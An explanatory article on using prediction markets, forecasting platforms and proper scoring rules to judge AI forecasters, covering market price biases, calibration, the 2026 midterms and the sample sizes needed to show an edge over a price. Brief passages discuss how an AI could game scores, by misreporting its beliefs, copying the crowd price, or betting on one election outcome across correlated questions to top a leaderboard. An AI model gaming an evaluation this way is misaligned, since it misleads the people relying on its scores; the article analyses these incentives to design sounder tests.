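# Markets and prediction platforms as external checks on AI forecasting claims

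## Markets, forecasting platforms and how forecasts are scored

A prediction market is an exchange for contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. A forecasting platform collects probabilities from its users and scores them later, without trading. Both began as attempts to pool what many people know about the future, and researchers now also use them to check the forecasts of AI systems.

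Readers need an external check on AI forecasts because the supporting reasoning is hard to judge. Suppose an AI system gives a 30% chance that a ceasefire will last until the end of the year, and supports the figure with forty pages of analysis. Most readers cannot audit those pages, and judging them by how sensible they sound works badly. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,190 written rationales from ACE, a geopolitical forecasting tournament that the US intelligence research agency IARPA sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Other forecasters had rated each rationale for usefulness without seeing the accompanying probability. Their ratings correlated at only 0.07 with the accuracy of the forecast but at 0.62 with the square root of the word count, although length was almost unrelated to accuracy. Luck in the outcomes explains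 part of the weak correlation with accuracy, since even the best automated measure of reasoning quality reached only 0.23 on the same forecasts. Ratings averaged over many rationales by the same person were more informative (0.40), but a reader with a single AI forecast has no such average. People seem no better at judging AI explanations. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports that longer explanations raised people's confidence without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

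So the reader has to check the forecast against something outside its rationale, such as the eventual outcome, a market price, or the judgment of a panel of people with good forecasting records. Developers and researchers use these standards to support claims of very different strength. The weakest claim is that an AI matches the crowd. A stronger one is that it beats the market, which implies that it has information or judgment that traders lack. The strongest is that its probabilities deserve trust on questions where nobody can check them. Evidence that an AI matches the crowd does not automatically support the stronger claims, because the AI may have copied the crowd, and an unchecked question may have no crowd to copy.

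### Contracts and prices

Kalshi, an American exchange, pairs each YES contract with a NO contract. Its *Working with Event Contracts* gives an example in which one user pays 60 cents for YES and another pays 40 cents for NO. The YES holder collects the combined dollar if the event happens, and the NO holder collects it otherwise. Both pay in advance, so neither can lose more than their stake.

A contract that pays 1 dollar with probability q is worth q dollars on average, so people read its price as a probability. If YES costs 60 cents, someone who thinks the event 70% likely expects to gain 10 cents by buying it, which pushes the price up. Someone who thinks the event 50% likely expects to gain the same amount by buying NO at 40 cents, which pushes the price of YES down. The price settles where the money on the two sides balances. This does not establish Kalshi's conclusion that prices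 should reflect the true probabilities, because some of the money may come from people who are ill-informed or are hedging a risk elsewhere. Prices are biased as a result, and the size of the biases can only be measured from data.

A market has two prices at any moment, one for buying and one for selling. If YES is on offer at 42 cents and NO at 61 cents, the pair costs $1.03, and the extra 3 cents are the spread. A seller of NO at 61 cents is in effect bidding 39 cents for YES. Analysts usually take the midpoint between 39 and 42 cents, or 40.5%, as the market's probability, as Dan Schwarz does in Asterisk (2026). When the spread is wide, the midpoint can be a price at which nobody would trade.

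Someone must then decide what happened. This decision, called the resolution, settles both bets and scores, and each platform handles it differently. Kalshi specifies each contract's rules and source of information in advance and determines the result from them, according to its *Market Outcomes*. On Polymarket, which trades in crypto tokens, anyone can propose an outcome by posting a bond, typically $750. The proposal stands if nobody objects within two hours. If someone objects again in a second round, holders of UMA, a separate crypto token, vote on the outcome. Manifold uses play money, called mana, and lets the person who created a market resolve it, with moderators stepping in only in exceptional cases. Questions there can therefore be as subjective as whether the creator will enjoy something. Because people decide the outcomes on all these platforms, a dataset of resolved questions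 may occasionally include outcomes that are wrong or contested.

Metaculus users submit probabilities without trading shares or staking anything. The site combines their forecasts into a Community Prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Administrators resolve the questions, but they can also declare a question ambiguous if the facts remain unclear or annul it if one of its assumptions fails. In either case, nobody gets a score. Metaculus says in *Less Noise, More Truth* that it "is not a prediction market". The difference matters for AI testing because a Kalshi price is an offer that somebody else can accept, whereas a Metaculus forecast is only a reported number.

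Billions of dollars now change hands each month on real-money prediction markets, but most of the trading is on a few subjects. Schwarz, who runs a company that sells AI forecasting, puts sports at roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading volume and finds that sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% of Polymarket's. Someone who wants to check an AI's forecast about a vaccine programme may find little trading or no market at all.

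A panel of skilled people can cover such gaps if forecasting skill lasts, and it appears to. In ACE, Karvetski and colleagues found a correlation of 0.70 between a person's accuracy in one season and the next, on a measure that also gives credit for answering more questions. No other indicator they tried did as well. Superforecasters are people with an outstanding record in past tournaments. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) recruited them, alongside members of the general public, as a comparison group for *ForecastBench*, a running test of AI forecasters.

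### Scoring a probability

The most common measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The following example uses two invented forecasters, Anna and Boris, and four questions.

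| Question | Outcome | Anna | Squared error | Boris | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate cut by June | Yes | 70% | 0.0900 | 95% | 0.0025 |
| Bill passes | No | 20% | 0.0400 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Strike ends this month | No | 30% | 0.0900 | 5% | 0.0025 |
| Drug wins approval | No | 10% | 0.0100 | 80% | 0.6400 |
| Brier score | | | 0.058 | | 0.162 |

Boris came closer on three of the four questions but still lost badly, because squaring gives large errors more weight. The logarithmic score penalizes confident errors even more heavily. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so a perfect forecast scores 0 and all others score below 0. Anna averages −0.26 and Boris −0.44. The penalty grows steeply near certainty. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% adds 0.009 to the score if the event happens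 and subtracts 2.3 if it does not. A forecast of 0% for something that happens scores minus infinity, whereas the worst possible Brier score on a question is 1.

Metaculus bases its tournament rankings on the logarithmic score. Its Peer score is the average difference between one forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's on the same question, times 100. If Anna and Boris were the only entrants, the drug question would give her about +150 and him about −150. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, so they measure how well each forecaster did relative to the other entrants.

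Both the Brier and the logarithmic score are proper, meaning that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they really believe. Not every plausible rule has this property. Suppose the score were simply the probability given to the actual outcome, and the question were whether a fair die will show a six. Metaculus works out that an honest 17% would earn 0.72 on average and a dishonest 5% would earn 0.80, so the rule pays people to exaggerate. For the Brier score a line of algebra shows why exaggeration fails. If the forecaster believes q and reports p, the expected score is

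q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero only when p equals q. An AI that believes 30% expects a score of 0.21 if it reports 30%, and 0.25 if it reports 10%. Simple accuracy, the share of forecasts on the right side of 50%, does not discourage such misreporting, because a forecast of 51% counts the same as one of 99%.

Honesty cannot remove the remaining term, q(1 − q), so comparing raw Brier scores can be misleading. Anyone who knows that a question is near-certain will get a low score on it. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine a test with 50 coin-flip questions and 50 on rare events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts every rare event perfectly but has no insight into the coin flips scores about 0.125. A forecaster who cannot tell which rare events will happen but reduces the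 average error on the coin flips from 0.25 to 0.15 gets a better score, about 0.1.

It therefore helps to compare a forecaster's score with the score from answering every question with the overall frequency of YES. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, did this for resolved Polymarket questions, which they put to several language models without access to search. Four Claude models scored between 0.183 and 0.192, better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. But the constant forecast at the YES frequency scored 0.216, so the models gained only 0.024 to 0.033 from reading the individual questions.

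### Why calibration is not enough

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives each of many events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. A forecaster who knows almost nothing can still be well calibrated, so calibration alone is not enough reason to trust an AI whose reasoning people cannot follow.

Paleka and colleagues use a papal conclave to show that a better-calibrated forecaster can be less informative. Forecasters estimate the chance that each of 100 cardinals will become pope. One who gives everyone 1% is perfectly calibrated, since one in a hundred is elected. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. Her forecasts are more useful to anyone who wants to know about the conclave, but they are less well calibrated. One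 of her five 10% forecasts came true, a rate of 20%, and none of the 0.5% ones did.

The informed forecaster also has the better Brier score, 0.0085 against 0.0099 for the uniform forecast. A standard decomposition, due to the meteorologist Allan Murphy, splits the score into miscalibration, minus resolution (here in a second sense: how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones), plus the uncertainty in the questions themselves. The uniform forecaster has 0 − 0 + 0.0099, and the informed one has 0.0005 − 0.0019 + 0.0099. Her poor calibration raises her score slightly, but telling the cardinals apart lowers it by nearly four times as much.

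### One outcome, many outcomes

These measures reveal little about a single forecast. If the ceasefire lasts, that will not show that the AI's 30% was wrong, because events with a 30% chance happen often. A reader who had thought 30% and 60% equally likely to be the correct probability should now favour 60% by two to one, which is a modest shift. The ranking in the worked example also depends on a single outcome, the regulator's decision. If the drug had been approved, Boris would have scored 0.012 and Anna 0.258, which would have reversed their order.

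Scoring more questions reduces the effect of luck, but slowly. Among 100 independent events that each have a 30% chance, luck alone can easily produce anything from 21 to 39 occurrences. With about 1,500 questions, Li and colleagues still had a margin of error of roughly 0.01 on each model's Brier score, a sizeable fraction of the advantage they were measuring. Real questions are also rarely independent. One election can decide dozens of them, and a forecaster who guesses it correctly will appear skilled on all of them.

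One way to collect hundreds of outcomes is a live test, which uses questions whose answers do not yet exist when the forecast is made. Karger and colleagues designed ForecastBench this way, and it gives AI systems 1,000 new questions every two weeks. The drawback is delay, since some of its questions have deadlines ten years away, when the model that answered them will probably no longer be of interest.

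A backtest avoids the wait for questions to resolve by asking the AI to forecast already resolved ones as if from an earlier date. Later information can reach the forecaster, though, and this temporal leakage is hard to rule out. Li and colleagues ran a backtest whose main results cover questions that resolved from June 30, 2025 onwards, but they list training cutoffs after that date for three of the four Claude models. Any leak would presumably have improved the models' scores, so their thin margin over the constant forecast, if anything, overstates their forecasting ability.

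### Three uses of a price

In either kind of test a market price can do three different jobs, and much confusion about AI forecasting comes from running them together.

A platform's crowd forecast can substitute for an outcome that isn't known yet. While a market question remains open, Karger and colleagues score a forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, then replace that score with one based on the outcome once the question resolves. They do this because crowd forecasts tend to approach the truth as the resolution date nears. If the crowd forecasts 40% and the AI forecasts 80%, the AI's provisional score is 0.16. If the event then happens, the AI's final score is 0.04, better than the crowd's 0.36. Until the question resolves, the AI's disagreement counts as error whether or not it is right, so copying the crowd is the safest policy. Scoring against the crowd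 can therefore show that an AI matches the crowd, but not that it is better.

An AI's edge over a market is the market's Brier score minus the AI's on the same questions, with the market's prices scored as forecasts once the outcomes are known. A positive edge means the AI did better. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026) compared four AI agents with betting odds on 104 matches. The odds scored 0.469 and the best agent 0.471, an edge of −0.002, which is too small over 104 matches to rank one above the other.

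Finally, forecasters can trade against a market price. *Prediction Arena* (2026) has AI models trade real capital at live market prices. A model that puts an event at 55% when the contract costs 40 cents expects to make 15 cents per contract, before fees, and must decide how many to buy. Its account balance then shows whether disagreeing with the price made money. A model that agrees with the price has no reason to trade, so it earns nothing even if its probability was accurate.

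## How accurate market prices are

All three uses of a price assume that it is close to the true probability. The usual reason given is that trading can combine information that no single trader has. For example, a dockworker who knows that a strike vote will fail can profit by buying NO, which lowers the price of YES. The economist Friedrich Hayek made the general argument about prices in 1945, and the researchers who started the Iowa Electronic Markets, an early election exchange, relied on it. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2005) objected that the argument was too vague to justify reading a price as a probability, and worked out what can be inferred from a price when traders simply disagree.

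### Prices and beliefs

Manski's traders care only about expected profit, and each has a fixed budget that is unrelated to what they believe. Anyone who thinks YES even slightly too cheap puts the whole budget into it, and everyone else puts theirs into NO. Since each pair of contracts combines p dollars of YES money with 1 − p dollars of NO money, the price must satisfy

p = the share of traders whose belief is above p.

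Suppose 100 traders each bet $10. Thirty of them think an event is 90% likely, and seventy think it is 20% likely, so the average belief is 41%. The price will be 30 cents, because the optimists' $300 then buys 1,000 YES contracts and the pessimists' $700 buys 1,000 NO contracts at 70 cents. If the optimists believed 35% instead of 90%, the average belief would drop to 24.5%, but the price would still be 30 cents because they would still spend $300 on YES. Manski shows that when the price is p, the average belief can lie anywhere between p² and 2p − p². For a price of 30 cents, that is from 9% to 51%.

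Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that people seldom stake everything on a slight disagreement. They assume instead that traders have logarithmic utility, which means that a given percentage change in wealth matters equally to rich and poor. A trader with wealth y and belief q then buys

y(q − p) / (p(1 − p))

Each trader buys YES contracts in proportion to the gap between their belief and the price p, where a negative number means buying NO. If wealth is unrelated to belief, the two sides balance exactly when p is the average belief. In the example, the price becomes 41 cents. The price reflects the optimists' stronger conviction because they now stake 83% of their money, while the pessimists stake only 51%.

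With other attitudes to risk, the price no longer exactly matches the average belief, but the gap is usually small. When Wolfers and Zitzewitz spread beliefs evenly over a range of ten percentage points, the price typically stayed within a point of the average. They also found that real prices were close to the average forecast in Probability Football, a free contest in which an average of 1,320 people gave a probability for each American football game. Their reply to Manski seems right for everyday questions, and his widest bounds require traders to fall into two extreme camps. Traders might come closer to that split on a bitterly partisan question, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz expect larger gaps when opinions are widely spread or the price is near 0 or 1 dollar.

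If wealth and belief are related, the price becomes an average of traders' beliefs weighted by wealth. This makes the price more accurate if good forecasters have grown rich by trading, and less accurate if the rich traders are merely confident. The average belief can also be wrong, because errors that everyone takes from the same poll or news story do not cancel out as independent errors tend to. Traders who follow one another make this worse, and DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that researchers who studied the 2024 election markets suspect such herding.

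### How prices go wrong

The best-documented error is the overpricing of long shots. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found that buyers of Kalshi contracts costing 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while buyers of those costing more than 50 cents earned a small profit. The paper used 313,972 prices from 46,282 contracts between 2021 and April 2025, taking the last trade and earlier ones at 24-hour intervals, going back up to ten days. It excluded contracts with less than $1,000 of trading or a final spread above 20 cents.

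Part of the explanation is that people overestimate small chances. In the model that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to these returns, the average trader's belief lies 6% to 12% of the way from the true probability to 50%. Disagreement adds to the losses, because the most optimistic traders accept existing offers instead of waiting for a good price. Traders who accepted offers lost 31% per contract on average, compared with 10% for those who posted them. A larger dataset suggests a milder bias. In jonbecker's *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, which covers 72.1 million Kalshi trades, 5-cent contracts won 4.18% of the time. Counting trades presumably gives more weight to busy markets, whereas Bürgi and colleagues count every contract equally.

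A pricing error can lose bettors a large share of their stake while barely affecting forecast accuracy. The line that Bürgi and colleagues fit to YES contracts implies that those priced at 5 cents pay out about 3.4% of the time, those at 50 cents 50%, and those at 95 cents 96.5%. Someone who buys at 5 cents therefore loses almost a third of the stake on average, but the price is only 1.6 percentage points too high, which adds about 0.0002 to the market's Brier score.

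Fees and spreads allow pricing errors that nobody can profitably correct. During the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, Kalshi charged anyone who accepted an offer 0.07 × p(1 − p) dollars per contract, or 1.75 cents at a price of 50 cents. A trader who thought such a contract was one cent too cheap would have expected to lose money by buying it. The effect on prices also depends on the type of fee. Whelan's *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?* starts from a model in which the price equals the true probability. It shows that a fee on winnings generally makes the two differ, while a trading fee that is the same on both sides keeps them equal.

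Thin trading widens the gap. Bürgi and colleagues describe Kalshi's market on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025, six days before the official figure came out. YES was on offer at 32 cents and NO at 72, so the best bid for YES was 28 cents. The last trade had also been at 28 cents, which the site displayed as 28%. The midpoint was 30%, and someone who thought the probability was 31% had no reason to accept either offer. Only $33.60 worth of YES was available at 32 cents, with another $3,336 at 33 cents. Even on a statistic that investors everywhere watch, a trader could therefore have raised the lowest offer by a cent by spending $33.60.

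A long wait for the payout distorts prices even when everyone agrees on the probability. With interest rates at 5%, a trader will pay only about 95 cents for a contract that is certain to pay a dollar in a year. The opposite contract then costs about 5 cents despite being worthless. Earlier research that Bürgi and colleagues cite found this pattern on InTrade, an older exchange, where long shots were overpriced and favourites underpriced well before closing, but not shortly before it. The effect becomes severe for questions that take a decade to settle.

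Some people also trade for reasons other than belief. Fans who back their own team push its price up unless enough profit-seekers bet against them. Hedgers may knowingly overpay, as people do for fire insurance. In *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets*, Diercks, Katz and Wright (2026) suspect that the large institutions that trade interest-rate options do this. An institution that would suffer if rates stayed high may pay extra for a contract that compensates it, so the price overstates how likely traders think high rates are. Kalshi attracts more small investors, who have less to hedge.

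Professionals don't trade these errors away because, as Bürgi and colleagues point out, there is little money to be made. People who acquired contracts at 50 cents or more by posting offers earned 2.6% on average, but with a standard deviation of 33%. The median contract attracted only $8,982 in total stakes.

### What the measurements show

Despite these distortions, Kalshi's prices are informative. In Bürgi and colleagues' data, events with higher prices happen more often across the whole price range, and the average error shrinks as closing approaches, dropping steeply on the last day. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about two-thirds of the prices were either 10 cents or less or 90 cents or more, where the outcome was often nearly settled.

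When contracts were divided into fifths by trading volume, the long-shot bias was present in all five groups and only somewhat stronger in the one with the least volume. Among topics, it was strongest for cryptocurrencies and weaker for politics and entertainment. It appeared weaker in early 2025 than in 2024, which could mean that traders are learning.

For economic statistics, market prices can be compared with good professional forecasts. Diercks, a Federal Reserve economist, and two academic colleagues turned Kalshi's prices since 2022 into forecasts and compared them, on the day of each release, with the Bloomberg consensus, a survey of economists. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points.

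| Statistic | Bloomberg consensus | Kalshi median |
|---|---|---|
| Headline inflation | 0.081 | 0.063 |
| Core inflation (without food and energy) | 0.070 | 0.080 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.109 | 0.107 |

Only the difference for headline inflation is statistically significant, and only at the lenient 10% level. Diercks and colleagues also report that Kalshi's most likely outcome was right the day before every Federal Reserve interest-rate decision, a significant improvement on the futures market. The improvement comes from one meeting, in September 2024, when Kalshi's traders leaned towards the half-point cut that the Fed then made. Five months ahead, Kalshi was about as accurate as the New York Fed's survey of professionals, and its main advantage was that it updated continuously and gave a whole range of probabilities.

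That range was fairly well calibrated too. If a forecaster's probabilities are right, outcomes should land in each tenth of the forecast range about a tenth of the time. Kalshi came close, although low inflation and low unemployment occurred slightly more often than its prices implied, perhaps because traders paid a premium for protection against bad news. All of this evidence comes from a few years of monthly figures, which is a small sample.

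Election markets have a more mixed record. Clinton and Huang, in *Prediction Markets?*, examined more than 2,500 markets on four exchanges during the last five weeks of the 2024 US presidential campaign. According to the summary in Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets*, 93% of the markets on PredictIt predicted the outcome better than chance, compared with 78% on Kalshi and 67% on Polymarket. These figures are a poor basis for ranking the exchanges, because the exchanges didn't all list the same questions and the figures don't show how much the markets beat chance by. The more damaging finding is that identical contracts had different prices on different exchanges, and traders hadn't eliminated the difference. At most one of those prices can have been the right probability.

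### The 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections of November 2026 were a larger test. Kalshi's election markets took in over $2.5 billion during the cycle, against $1.3 billion in 2024, according to Reuters' *Prediction markets get Democratic win right, with a few surprises* (2026). On the eve of the vote, the two big exchanges gave the Democrats about a 94% chance of winning the House and 76% of winning the Senate, and the Democrats won both. The markets missed some individual races, notably a Democratic win in South Carolina. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Polymarket's election forecasts were about 98% accurate, but that figure is inflated by the many seats that are safe for one party and easy to predict.

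The New York Times compared prediction markets with forecasts built on polls and other indicators. Its analysis, quoted in Political Wire's *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that the markets were no better for most of the race but pulled ahead close to election day, when the polls had gone stale. G. Elliott Morris, who heads one of the polling models, writes in *The New York Times finds FiftyPlusOne was the most accurate forecaster* (2026) that the newspaper used Brier scores over the last 90 days and that his own model came first overall. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but he also concedes that the markets beat his model on individual races in the final days. Mark's Math's *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions* (2026) found Polymarket more accurate on House races than the statistician Nate Silver's model, but cautioned against generalising from one election.

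Skilled forecasters did slightly better than the market in a small comparison. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) scored the company's own superforecasters at 0.086 and Polymarket at 0.101 (lower is better) on 16 races, using forecasts from the day before the election. Alaska was undecided at the time, and a Republican win there would have changed the scores to 0.108 and 0.130. The gap depends heavily on a few races. In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the winning Democrat a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%, which accounts for about two-fifths of the difference. The superforecasters were also more confident than Polymarket in the winning Democrats in Ohio, Michigan and Kansas. They may have read each state better or made one good guess about the national mood, and 16 races on a single night are too few to tell which.

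### Volume and usefulness

Sport makes up roughly 90% of Kalshi's trading, so the billions of dollars traded on these exchanges are little evidence of how well they price questions of public importance. Schwarz tried to isolate those questions in an article for Asterisk. He started with about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket, mostly from January 2024 to early March 2026, removed categories such as sport, cryptocurrency and celebrity news, and used AI tools to sort the rest. That left 6,797 markets that might be useful to somebody. Trading in them is now about $466 million a month, below its peak around the 2024 election, and the median market draws $42,000, about half as much as it did then.

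| Purpose | Markets | Total volume | Where much of the money went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring risks | 2,821 | $3.8 billion | Geopolitical conflict |
| Predicting policy | 1,710 | $1.42 billion | Government shutdowns, the next Federal Reserve chair, TikTok |
| Interpreting news | 1,647 | $1.25 billion | Federal Reserve interest rates (85%) |
| Checking leaders' claims | 184 | $173 million | The Epstein files (two-thirds) |

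Schwarz bases his case for the markets mostly on the first row. In June 2025, traders put the chance of an American strike on Iran's nuclear programme that week at 58%, while many Middle East experts dismissed the prospect. It later emerged that seven B-2 bombers were already on their way. Shipping companies and energy traders can act on such numbers, and newspapers increasingly quote them. Schwarz also values the 196 markets on tariffs, which he thinks produced accurate information unavailable elsewhere.

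Schwarz argues that prediction markets can track a known danger but rarely reveal a new one, because a story usually has to be big already before it attracts enough traders. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets, the kind that experts had advocated, drew about $8,000 each, and no hospital system or disease-tracking body seems to have used them. A week before the Omicron variant arrived, one of them put the chance of German cases exceeding 35,000 at 3%, and cases did exceed that number. Interest-rate markets are busy, but futures and professional economists already provide similar forecasts. The few dozen markets on AI, with $25 million in trading between them, are often about which model will lead a public popularity vote that week, which is not much help in choosing a supplier or writing a law. Schwarz sells AI forecasts and expects chatbots to outdo the markets, so he has a reason to criticize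 them. Still, a lack of readers makes the markets less useful but doesn't show that they are inaccurate.

He found that higher volume went with more accurate prices in markets lasting 90 days or more, which made up roughly a quarter of his sample. He found no statistically significant relationship in shorter markets. He suspects that popular topics draw uninformed traders first and experts later, or that a few people placing large bets account for much of the volume. Volume is also a poor measure of depth because it adds up past trades, some of which may be fake. Whether someone with better information can profit from correcting the price depends on the offers standing at that moment.

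A market price is a good standard for judging an AI's forecasts when the spread is narrow, substantial money is on offer near the midpoint, settlement is at most weeks away, and the wording is clear. If the wording is vague, traders are partly forecasting how the referee will rule. Prices between about 20 and 80 cents are also safer than extreme ones for anyone who cares about relative error, since a forecast of 5% is more than double a true probability of 2%.

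Nobody seems to have counted the questions that meet all these conditions, but we can make a rough guess from Schwarz's figures. About three-quarters of his 6,797 markets lasted less than 90 days. If half of those were liquid enough and clearly worded, about 2,500 would qualify over 26 months, or roughly a hundred a month across the two largest exchanges. Half is a generous assumption, given how little the median market trades. Many of the qualifying questions would also concern the same war or Federal Reserve meeting, so the number of independent tests is smaller.

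## Scoring an AI forecaster against a market price

Even when a question is well priced, a score that compares an AI with the market can be misleading, depending on how it uses the price. Let p be the AI's forecast, q the market price at the same moment, and π the true probability, meaning the best estimate anyone could make from the information then available. Nobody observes π, but including it in the algebra shows which forecasts a score rewards.

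### The price in place of the outcome

When a forecast p is scored against the market price q instead of the outcome, the score is (p − q)², so an AI does best by copying the price. Forecasts equally far above and below the price get the same score, even if only one is closer to the true probability. If the price is 40% and the true probability is 60%, an AI that reports 60% scores 0.04, and so does an AI that reports 20%, although 20% is further from the true probability than the price is.

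The provisional scores that Karger and colleagues originally gave open questions on ForecastBench were less crude, because they compared each forecast with a crowd forecast that was updated every night. A forecast from early June would be compared with the crowd's forecast at the end of June. By then the crowd has seen news that neither it nor the model had at the start, so its new forecast is a partial check on both the model's forecast and its own earlier one. In the first few nights the crowd forecast has barely moved, and the score measures little except agreement. When a model skipped a market question, Karger and colleagues used the crowd forecast from the due date instead, to keep anyone from gaining an advantage by scraping the market websites. A model could therefore match the crowd's accuracy on a question by skipping it, though the top models answered every question.

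Distance from the price can still help compare two versions of the same system. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) describe a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater. On 1,750 forecasts for markets that were still open, its average squared distance from the price was 0.052 with web search and 0.091 without. They take this as evidence that search helps, which is reasonable if prices are informative. They also point out that a perfect forecaster would not score 0 on this measure, so the system's quality can't be judged from the 0.052 alone.

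Developers face the same problem if they train a model on prices. A price is a less extreme training target than an outcome of 0 or 1, but *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model trained only on market predictions will struggle to outperform the market.

Copying can also inflate an AI's score on real outcomes if researchers have shown it the price. That score should then be compared with the price-copying score, which is what the AI would have got by submitting the price it was shown. Karger and colleagues gave some models the crowd forecast in the prompt. Their best overall system scored 0.109 on the market questions that people also answered, while the crowd forecast scored 0.097 (lower is better). As Alur and colleagues observe, that system would have done better by repeating the number in its prompt.

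### The price as the score to beat

Scoring both the AI and the price against the outcome removes the reward for copying. If x is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the AI's edge on one question is (q − x)² − (p − x)². On average the market scores (q − π)² + π(1 − π) and the AI scores (p − π)² + π(1 − π). The last term is the same for both, so it cancels:

expected edge = (q − π)² − (p − π)².

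The difficulty of the questions, which makes raw Brier scores hard to compare, therefore doesn't affect the expected edge. An AI that copies the price has an edge of exactly zero. Its expected edge is positive only if its forecast is closer to the true probability than the price is. Moving from the price in the right direction is not enough, because the forecast can overshoot. If the price is 40% and the true probability is 50%, an AI that forecasts 65% has an expected edge of −0.0125.

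The market price must come from the same moment as the forecast, since a later price reflects news that the AI never saw. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) corrected for this on 208 Manifold questions by using the price on each model's training cutoff date. Every model's Brier score was still 1.61 to 2.64 times the market's, so later news did not explain the whole gap.

### How many questions a test needs

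In the most favourable case, the AI knows the true probability π and the price is off by d. Its expected edge is then d², which is much smaller than the effect of chance on any one question. For example, if the price is 40% and the AI correctly says 50%, its edge is +0.11 if the event happens and −0.09 if it doesn't. The average edge is 0.01, and chance moves the result 0.10 above or below that.

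The standard deviation of the edge on one question is 2d√(π(1 − π)). Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derive the equivalent formula for any pair of forecasts, for a contest in which AI agents compete against Polymarket prices. A common requirement is that a test should have an 80% chance of detecting a real edge and only a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. For that, the expected edge has to be 2.8 times its standard error, so the number of independent questions needed is

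n = 2.8² × 4π(1 − π)d² / d⁴ = 7.84 × 4π(1 − π) / d².

For questions with a true probability near 50%, this gives the following numbers.

| Error in the price | Expected edge | Standard deviation per question | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.0025 | 0.05 | 3,136 |
| 10 points | 0.01 | 0.10 | 784 |
| 20 points | 0.04 | 0.20 | 196 |

If the two largest exchanges produce roughly a hundred suitable questions a month, detecting a 5-point error takes more than two and a half years, by which time the model will be out of date. Questions with extreme probabilities have less noise, but the errors are also smaller. The long-shot bias that Bürgi and colleagues found on Kalshi makes a 5-cent contract about 1.6 points too expensive. Even if an AI corrected this bias perfectly, it would take about 4,000 independent contracts to show it.

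Nechepurenko and Shuvalov give a more encouraging estimate of about 350 predictions to detect an edge of 0.02. They use a one-sided test, which makes significance somewhat easier to reach, and assume that the AI and the price typically differ by 15 points. Near 50%, however, those assumptions imply that the market is wrong by about 14 points on a typical question and that the AI is almost exactly right. In their own simulation, three agents that had information about the true probabilities finished 350 predictions with edges of only 0.003 to 0.005, none of them statistically significant.

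All these numbers hold only for independent questions, and questions that depend on the same election are not independent. If questions come in groups of m and their edges have a correlation of ρ within each group, the required number of questions is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.3, it rises from 3,136 to about 11,600.

Correlation between questions also rewards gambling. Paleka and colleagues imagine an AI in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025. It could pick a winner of the presidential election and answer every other question as if that result were settled. This would earn an excellent score half the time, giving the AI a much better chance of topping a leaderboard than if it reported its true uncertainty.

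The formula also helps in reading published comparisons. *TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) compared ten models with Kalshi prices at five points in the lives of 150 markets. The models could search the web but not see the price. Just after opening, four of them beat the market, and the best, Claude Opus 4.5, had a Brier score 17% lower than the price's. Just before closing, its score was 83% higher than the price's. Across all five points it was 7% higher, and no model beat the market overall.

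The models' early lead could be luck, because 150 questions near 50% are only enough to reliably detect price errors of about 23 points or more, and Lee and colleagues give no confidence intervals. A real lead is plausible, though, since few traders set the early prices, which should make them easier to beat. The percentages near closing probably exaggerate the models' weakness, because the market's Brier score is usually tiny by then, so even a small gap is a large percentage of it.

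### A later price as a partial outcome

There is a way to need fewer questions. Instead of waiting for the outcome, a researcher can wait for a later price, r, and use it in place of x. The edge is then

(q − r)² − (p − r)² = q² − p² − 2r(q − p).

Because r only appears multiplied by a constant, the expected edge depends only on r's average. If the later price is unbiased (equal to π on average), the expected edge is the same as with real outcomes. The noise is smaller because a price usually moves less than an outcome, which goes all the way to 0 or 1. Near 50%, an outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the later price has a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise falls to a fifth and the number of questions needed falls to a twenty-fifth, from 3,136 to about 125, which would take a little over a month at a hundred questions a month.

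*Using Proxies to Improve Forecast Evaluation* (2021) proves a general version of this result. An unbiased proxy for the outcome preserves the ranking of two forecasts, and the comparison is more precise if the proxy varies less than the outcome does. According to *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction* (2019), scores that use a proxy built from forecasters' own reports reflect accuracy only if the proxy is unbiased.

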